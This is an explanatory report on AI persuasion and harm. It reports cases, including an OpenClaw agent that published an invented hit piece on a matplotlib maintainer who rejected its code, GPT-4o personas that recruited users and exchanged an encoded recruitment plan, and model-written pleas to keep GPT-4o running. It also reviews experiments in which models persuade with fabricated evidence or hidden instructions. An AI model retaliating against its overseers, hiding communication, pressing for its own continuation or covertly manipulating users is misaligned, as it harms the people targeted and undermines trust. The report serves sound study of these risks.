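Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Volunteers like him review changes that strangers propose. AI agents had begun submitting so many low-quality proposals that the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in each one. When an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change in February 2026, Shambaugh saw that it was an agent and closed the proposal.

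The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words under its own name. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion with the message "Judge the code, not the coder", quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. In a second post, the agent drew lessons from the dispute, including that research into a person's history could be a weapon.

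The accusation was more persuasive because it was partly true. Shambaugh had rejected the code because an agent wrote it. But the post did not mention that this mattered because the project had set the task aside for new programmers to practise on. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

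#### Did anyone tell it to?

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer with little supervision. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In a statement published by Shambaugh, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on a proposal, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it was doing.

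OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. The operator shared what was supposedly this agent's copy. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. It did not mention retaliation or Shambaugh. The file invited the agent to rewrite it over time, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

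Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. The activity data he collected supports his view. The account was active around the clock for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in, and the posts came too fast for a human to have researched and written them by hand. The agent also apologised afterwards and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it.

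However, the operator is anonymous and could have invented the statement and the file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, so the operator could have profited from the attention, although Shambaugh suspects that opportunists created it. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt one to do it. The 59-hour run doesn't rule out human direction, because a single message from the operator could have started the attack without leaving a trace in the public data. Three in four seems a fair estimate of the chance that the agent acted by itself, which leaves a real chance that a person used it for ordinary harassment.

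#### How readers reacted

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. Commenters did so mostly where people had linked directly to its blog, and less where readers had seen his account or the full discussion. He concludes that the attack worked. His figure is an impression, not a survey result, and some of those commenters probably disliked the project's policy already. But the pattern he describes is what one would expect if the agent's one-sided account was persuading people. The attack did not achieve its apparent purpose, since the project still did not accept the agent's code.

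The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he understood agents, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and could spend hours that same day writing a reply. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* nonetheless describes a "tremendous cost to his privacy" from going public.

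The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, and it kept proposing code to other projects. Its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts those projects, stopped around the time Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down. Willison recalls an earlier case from December, in which agents in AI Village, a public experiment, sent well-known programmers unwanted messages as "acts of kindness".

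### GPT-4o's "spiral personas", 2025

Unlike the earlier cases, which took place in public, the next one began in private conversations and became visible only because users published what their chatbots had written. In early April 2025, users of GPT-4o began to report that their chatbots had "awakened". The chatbots had taken names, claimed a form of self-awareness, and written at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez calls these characters spiral personas and describes reading through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand to find them.

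The accounts followed a similar course. A user introduced the persona on Reddit, posted less about their earlier interests, and soon let the chatbot write most of the posts. Some users pasted replies back and forth so that two personas could talk, and one joked that they were "being used as copy and paste bots". Many then took on projects for the persona, such as spreading prompts that would produce similar characters, building websites, publishing manifestos, or campaigning for AI rights. The campaigns' grievance was that people were denying conscious beings memory, continuity and legal protection.

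In a follow-up from March 2026, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, a high share for something that takes so much effort. But Lopez found these people because they were already posting for a persona, so the sample leaves out users who had the same conversations and dismissed them or never posted. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many GPT-4o users would take up a cause if the model suggested one. According to Lopez, the people affected came from all backgrounds, but the strongest predictors were heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. These are impressions from public posts, without a comparison group.

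Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted this, but the users' role is less clear. In the few full conversations that Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in a prompt designed to awaken a persona. When Lopez tried a few such prompts on a later model, they worked about half the time. According to the CivAI article, however, the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously. It would be a much more serious failure if a user asked for help with a spreadsheet and ended up running a website for a conscious spiral than if the user asked for a mystical character and the model played along. Lopez's evidence suggests that both kinds of case occurred but cannot establish how common each is.

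#### Willing participants?

The first long comment under Lopez's original post raises a serious objection. The commenter argues that if the humans thought a sentient being was in distress, then posting strange texts on its behalf was misguided altruism, and "parasitism" is the wrong word because hosts do not usually volunteer. The commenter adds that one could also describe Christianity as a kind of text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in, but that this would miss that Christians act as they do because they believe it is true.

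Lopez accepted that many of these users acted from altruism and curiosity, but replied that their consent does not make the relationship harmless. Many also seemed to act on an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Lopez tried to write that most cases did no harm, but felt unable to say so honestly.

For the purposes of persuasion, the two positions are compatible, because a user can be entirely willing and still act on a belief that a model gave them without good evidence. The commenter is right that the belief drives the user's actions, so its origin matters. The timing suggests that it came from the model, or at least from a change in it. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise in early April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March and before the sycophantic update later in April. But users were also sharing prompts for awakening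 personas, so some of the growth was probably imitation.

Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely spread without any human or machine intending it, but also considers the possibility of a strategy. In one exchange between two personas, which they had encoded so that a casual reader could not follow it, Lopez found a plan for recruiting people and a schedule of daily posts. The same exchange prohibited lethal force. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that develops the idea of unintended spread, argues that a pattern of text is being copied rather than a persona. Versions that get people to repost them become more common, as chain letters do, whether or not the persona means well. The essay predicted that distinct strains would emerge by late 2026, and accepted that it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform by then.

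The wave receded in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. About half of the accounts that Lopez was following have since stopped posting about spirals. Some people had already recovered after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie. One apologised on Reddit for all their earlier posts and wrote that the chatbot had been inducing psychosis in them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 set off a protest under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. If GPT-4o had persuaded its users to defend it, this would be the most consequential case so far, because OpenAI reversed its decision.

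The users' own explanations are mostly more ordinary. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and Lai argues that this turned private disappointment into collective protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and reports a similar mixture, including complaints that the replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI had managed the change badly.

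OpenAI caused some of the grievance itself. It had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. In November 2025, an employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon". People who were fond of the model could take offense at this without any prompting from it, and Wu includes such remarks among the causes of the dispute.

The model did have some part in the campaign. Roon also wrote that he had received many private messages that asked for GPT-4o's return and were "clearly written by 4o". He understandably found this unsettling, but people use chatbots to write all sorts of letters. A user who decides to complain and asks GPT-4o for a draft is the author of the complaint for this section's purposes. It would be different if the model had proposed the complaint, but only the earlier part of those conversations could show that. Lopez first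 thought GPT-4o had been lucky to have such devoted fans and later became less sure that it was luck, but offered no direct evidence of a plan.

The evidence does not support the claim, which circulates online, that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's words. Roon described requests, and neither of Lopez's articles mentions a threat. Angry users may well have threatened someone in a dispute of this size, but there is no documented case of GPT-4o writing or suggesting a threat.

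### Reach, human involvement and action

| Case | Audience | What humans asked for | Duration | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Readers of public threads on X | An instruction about South Africa, unauthorised according to xAI | Hours to a day | No reported action by readers |
| Grok, July 2025 | Potentially millions on X | xAI asked for a bolder manner; users requested the violent posts | 16 hours, according to xAI | Threatening posts about Stancil; no reported attack |
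| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Readers of its blog and of the news coverage | Bug fixes and a blog; the operator denies ordering the attack | Six more days online after the attack | Some readers took its side; the code stayed out |
| Spiral personas, 2025 | An unknown number of GPT-4o users | Some users asked for a persona, others apparently did not | Months | Projects in about 30% of the cases that Lopez found |
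| Keep GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Users attached to the model, then OpenAI | Users wanted the model back, and some had it write their messages | About eight months of posts in Wu's study | OpenAI restored the model for six months |

No case combines a mass audience, an attack that nobody requested and people who acted on it. Grok had a mass audience, but a human had written the instruction it followed in May, and users asked for the threats it made in July. MJ Rathbun, a single agent with a blog, is the best candidate for an unrequested attack on a named person. Its post might have gone almost unread if Shambaugh had not answered it and journalists had not covered it.

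People did the most for the spiral personas, which had long private conversations with them, sometimes over months. They gave up hobbies and built websites. Grok's replies were a few hundred characters long and often went to people who had come to argue. This suggests that sustained private conversation influences people more than a public post does, though the users who got involved with a persona differed from the average X user in many other ways.

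Strangers noticed both Grok faults within hours because the replies were public and bizarre, but the personas spread for months before anyone described the pattern. In November 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* noted that researchers still lacked a systematic understanding of the harms from Grok's presence on X, the easiest of these settings to observe. Lopez could find the personas only because their users posted on Reddit. These accounts would not include anyone who did what a chatbot suggested and told nobody.

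## How well do AI systems change people's minds in experiments?

Incidents reveal little about how much a model changed anyone's mind, because nobody knows what Grok's readers or the spiral personas' followers would have believed without it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people, usually either to talk to a persuasive model or to do something else, and comparing the groups afterwards. Typically, about ten minutes of typed conversation moves opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled humans manage in the same format. Most of the change fades within months. In all of these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for.

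### Reading the effect sizes

Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Researchers then report the effect in percentage points, normally the average final rating of those who talked to a persuader minus the average in a comparison group. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a quarter of people moved by 40 and the rest not at all, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means that ten more people in every hundred signed.

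Some papers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread around the average. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, or 1.19 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 11 points. The spread was narrow because the experiment admitted only people whose belief started between 25 and 75. If the standard deviation had been 30 points, as it might be on a divisive issue, the same shift would have been 0.45 standard deviations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in a field experiment, which would be about one point if the standard deviation were 30 points.

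### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the persuader, they moved people by 9.4 points relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 3 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

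The researchers found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, and that using ten times the computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points. Later training could have a larger effect. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the user's mind most, and the user saw only that one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best commercial models gained only 0.6 points from this method. It resembles the training on user approval described earlier, except that the score predicted changes of opinion instead of thumbs-up ratings.

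Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently. The more persuasive version was the update of 27 March 2025, released shortly before the spiral personas multiplied. The experiment instructed the model to persuade people on British policy questions, so it cannot show that persuasiveness caused the personas. It does suggest that a routine product update can make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive, and that a developer who does not measure persuasiveness would probably not notice the change.

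The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy did as well as supplying facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values, which human campaigners often recommend, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

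Tailoring mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the model a person's views and background, or training it on such information, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of tailoring added more than 1. However, this comparison doesn't measure the adaptation that happens in any conversation, since even an untailored model responds to what the user writes. The models also had only a short profile of each person. A companion chatbot may have months of personal information a user has shared, and the experiment did not test how persuasive a model could be with that.

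The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An automated checker, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims across the study as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it had other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that a model starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate ones (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). A chatbot building a long case against the pensions director would soon run out of accurate claims too, because an audit contains a limited number of facts.

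With every method combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested whether a conversation with an AI model changed people's attitudes to the main candidates in three national elections. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the US experiment involved more than 2,300 people about two months before the 2024 election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. The model arguing for Donald Trump had a small effect, which Waldron puts at 1.51 points and a co-author quoted in Science in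 Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts at 2.3.

In experiments, AI chatbots shifted the views of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles by about 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the US. According to Scientific American, the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

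A likely reason for these differences is that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that information moves voters more when they know less about a candidate. If so, a chatbot would change people's minds about an obscure official more easily than about a president. Few people who ask a chatbot about a late pension know anything about the director, so the chatbot's account of him may be the only one they hear.

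Here too, the model was less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The models advocating right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers had told the models to be positive and respectful, and the models rarely tried to make people angry. The experiment therefore measured how well a chatbot can win support for a politician, which may be easier or harder than making people hate one.

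### Against debaters and canvassers

A shift of 10 points is easier to judge when compared with what a human can achieve in the same kind of conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. In the three experiments on opinions, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policies.

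| Human persuaders | How they qualified | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Among the best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Worked for a UK fundraising firm; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
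| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

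These experts' skills only partly fit the task. Debaters usually speak aloud to judges, and canvassers usually meet people in person, so a typed chat with a stranger gives the AI an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts, so the results don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a friend.

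The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. Public posts of a few hundred characters, like Grok's replies on X, probably lack much of this advantage.

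In a fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. For donations, neither effect was detectable about four and a half months after the conversations. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a popular chatbot can talk to the same person again the next day, and this study did not test whether repeated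 conversations would preserve the effect.

### Opinions and actions

A model can change what people do without changing their opinions much. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

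The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. Using facts about the issue to argue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. So a developer who tested only whether a model changes opinions could miss its ability to get people to act.

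In a further exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. In the pensions story, the man who is already furious may therefore be easier to move to action than the woman asking about her late payment. A chatbot that simply agreed with him would not change his opinion of the director, but it might make him more likely to act on it. However, signing a petition is legal and takes a minute or two. People who would do that for a cause they like may refuse anything riskier, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how many people would follow a call to violence.

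### Conspiracy theories

Persuading someone to believe a conspiracy theory is the closest these experiments come to creating a grievance, because such a theory usually accuses a person or group of secretly doing wrong. Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 US adults to name a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The study had no group without a persuader, because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups, so the figures compare each person's belief before and after.

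| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory, in points | Shift when arguing against it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When they were allowed to invent evidence, most models were about as good at spreading these theories as at refuting them. The standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, so its ordinary safeguards made little difference. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. But in the first experiment, fewer people made large shifts of at least 40 points towards the theory (7%) than away from it (16%).

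One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and their belief fell to 10.

Correction also worked on average. In the first experiment, it reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points less convinced than when they started. But the correction came immediately after the deception, from a model that had the full transcript. A chatbot company has its users' conversations and could in principle do the same, but only after noticing the problem. By then, some users might have believed the story for weeks and repeated it to other people.

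When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds less, but lowered belief about as much as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not do so, often because the facts it began to present contradicted the theory. When it did comply, it could still raise belief by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so an accuracy rule helps but does not solve the problem. A chatbot would be doing the same thing if it quoted the audit of the pensions office but omitted the cut to the office's budget.

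The other exception was GPT-5.2. When it was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a capable model can resist such instructions, though most of the models tested did not.

People were also more reluctant to spread a theory than to believe it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and chance could explain those increases. This is good for public debate, but a grievance could still spread among a chatbot's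 users while few of them posted about it, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political identification made no reliable difference.

### Do manipulative tactics work better?

The studies so far share several authors, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Rand is an author of the *Science*, *Nature* and conspiracy papers, and Hackenburg is the first author of the *Science* paper and of the studies of expert persuaders and petitions. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worked separately and tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of their company's own models. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, which is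 a harder test than comparing with a neutral chat.

The researchers measured beliefs and also actions that seemed real to participants. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a civic organisation. In the finance studies, they could invest a smaller bonus or ask to see an adviser. In the health studies, they could pay for a trial of a food supplement or ask for advice about it. Participants learned afterwards that the organisations, investment funds and supplements were fictitious.

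The model did best in finance, where talking to it changed people's minds and led them to invest more often than reading the cards did. Its effect was weaker in policy and weakest in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health studies, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. This is another sign that belief and action don't always change together.

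In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had explicit instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. But the explicit instructions did not make the model more effective at changing beliefs or behaviour in those studies. Across all three subjects, explicit manipulation had a clear advantage only in strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing preferences between supplements.

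How often a model used manipulative tactics probably failed to predict how well it persuaded people because the count includes both tactics that help and tactics that backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and making someone doubt their surroundings were associated with more. No tactic was associated with a change in behaviour. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, as the other studies suggest, a model that argues without manipulation also loses little persuasive power.

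The result for maligning people is the most relevant to grievances, but it is only a correlation. The tactic may have worked, or the model may have used it more with people who were already changing their minds. Similarly, the model may have used appeals to guilt more when a conversation was going badly.

### Hatred and violence

The model was always instructed to take a side in these experiments, so none of them measured unprompted persuasion. Participants had also agreed to a conversation about the subject, usually for payment. Someone who asks a model for a soup recipe has not agreed to such a conversation, and might skip a sentence blaming the pensions director. They might also be less guarded, because they would not expect an argument.

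None of the experiments were designed to make people hate a named person. Lin and colleagues used real candidates but instructed the AI models to be respectful. According to the preprint of the *Science* paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the researchers took topics from the polling company YouGov and removed those that directly mentioned individuals. Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose their own theories, and common subjects such as the moon landing and the 9/11 attacks concern governments more than any one official.

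The experiments do not measure violence, for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to people in an experiment, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for human research. Researchers can protect people from milder effects. Costello and colleagues warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, corrected the false claims before participants left, and used mock posts so that nobody would publish a conspiracy theory. Lin and colleagues assigned the direction of persuasion at random so that the experiment would not favour a candidate overall.

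These protections would not be enough for incitement. Participants cannot accept a risk on behalf of the people they might attack. A correction also reaches only those who stay for it, and in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before giving their final answers. If one person in 100,000 would act on a call to violence, an experiment as large as the *Science* study would produce fewer than one case on average, so measuring the rate would require a larger experiment that caused several attacks.

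Researchers could close part of the gap by inventing a pensions director, just as they have invented an investment fund. A chatbot would blame him without being asked, and the researchers would measure how angry participants became and whether they would sign a petition for his dismissal. Afterwards, they would tell participants that he does not exist. Such an experiment could test how well a model plants a grievance, but not how many people would hurt a real man because of it, so evidence about that has to come from violence that has already happened.

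## Does that persuasive power show up in everyday use?

Laboratory participants discuss a subject that the researchers have chosen, but ordinary users ask for things like trip plans and recipes, so a chatbot trying to persuade them has to work its arguments into those conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a preregistered field experiment from November 2026, is the closest test so far of persuasion under these conditions. For eight weeks, an everyday assistant covertly argued against its users' opinions on one economic policy. It shifted those opinions about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did. This result is reassuring about the average user, but much less informative about someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about a grievance.

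### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers, from Columbia and Yale, built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search, file uploads and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had about four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction in its system prompt, and 1,106 used the same assistant without that instruction. The other 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that overtly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

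The policy was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and household money. The hidden instruction was for the model to take the opposite side from each person on the policy. When a conversation touched on work, taxes or poverty, the model was to mention basic income and add a sentence or two for its side, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to raise the subject. Another model checked for mentions that looked forced, and the platform removed any that came in a reply's last paragraph.

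The researchers gave the model this instruction, so the persuasion was prompted. But a user would see much the same behavior if tampering or a training fault had given the model a mild bias.

The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the app's daily digest and suggested economic questions on its home screen for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income, and these mentions occurred in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Some were too balanced to count as arguments, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

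The hidden instruction shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 (about half a point). When the researchers treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure, the hidden instruction moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation moved it by 21. The 0.034 shift is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

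### Who noticed

On average, the stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. These averages could reflect a few participants who were certain or many who were faintly suspicious. The overt persuader's effect on perceived persuasion was about twelve times as large as the stealth chatbot's.

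The researchers conclude that a company trying to steer its users secretly would face a trade-off. Raising politics more often or arguing harder would give it more influence, but would also make users likelier to notice and leave. This is a good argument about a company acting deliberately, but a fault in a model isn't designed to go unnoticed. Grok, for example, answered a question about a baseball player's pay with claims about South Africa. A fault like that reaches many more people than an instruction to steer users discreetly would, but people notice it within hours.

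### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The models were able to persuade people about basic income. In a separate test before the launch, with 1,000 online participants, a single conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Something about ordinary use must have weakened the effect, and the experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of what it was.

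| Form of persuasion | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Hidden instruction, people it led the assistant to argue with | 0.068 |
| The same, among people with an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One overt conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |

About half the stealth group received an argument because of the instruction. Since an argument can only affect people who see it, the effect on those people was about twice the group average, at 0.068. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

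Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the survey measured opinions immediately after it, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read the assistant's remark weeks earlier. Among people whose chats gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This figure is less reliable than the others because people's own use of the chatbot, rather than chance, determined who was in this group. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the stealth effect was, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted a month. Laboratory effects usually fade.

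Taken at face value, these figures mean that rare exposure halved the effect and the passage of time halved it again. The remaining factor of about two and a half probably comes from how strong each message was and how much attention people paid to it. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone asking for help with a household budget can also skim past a remark about national policy, but would have to answer it in a conversation about that policy.

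An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the obstacle, because a hidden instruction did shift opinions when people were already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. These conversations involved both more attention and more argument, so the pilot cannot separate their effects.

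More passing remarks did not seem to persuade people more. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 arguments during the eight weeks, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. However, even the first group received fewer than two arguments in two months, so we can infer little from the comparison about a chatbot that returns to a subject every day.

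### People the experiment could not represent

In the pensions story, the user who wants a soup recipe is roughly like someone in the stealth group. He gets one sentence on a subject he did not raise, and he will probably ignore it. The woman whose payment is late raises the subject herself, reads the answer closely because she needs the money, and asks more questions. Her conversation is closer to the overt one, and she provides the opening that the researchers had such trouble finding.

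Basic income also gives people no one to blame. The researchers expect even smaller effects on polarising issues, where people have made up their minds, but an accusation against an obscure official is different because most people would have no prior opinion of him to defend.

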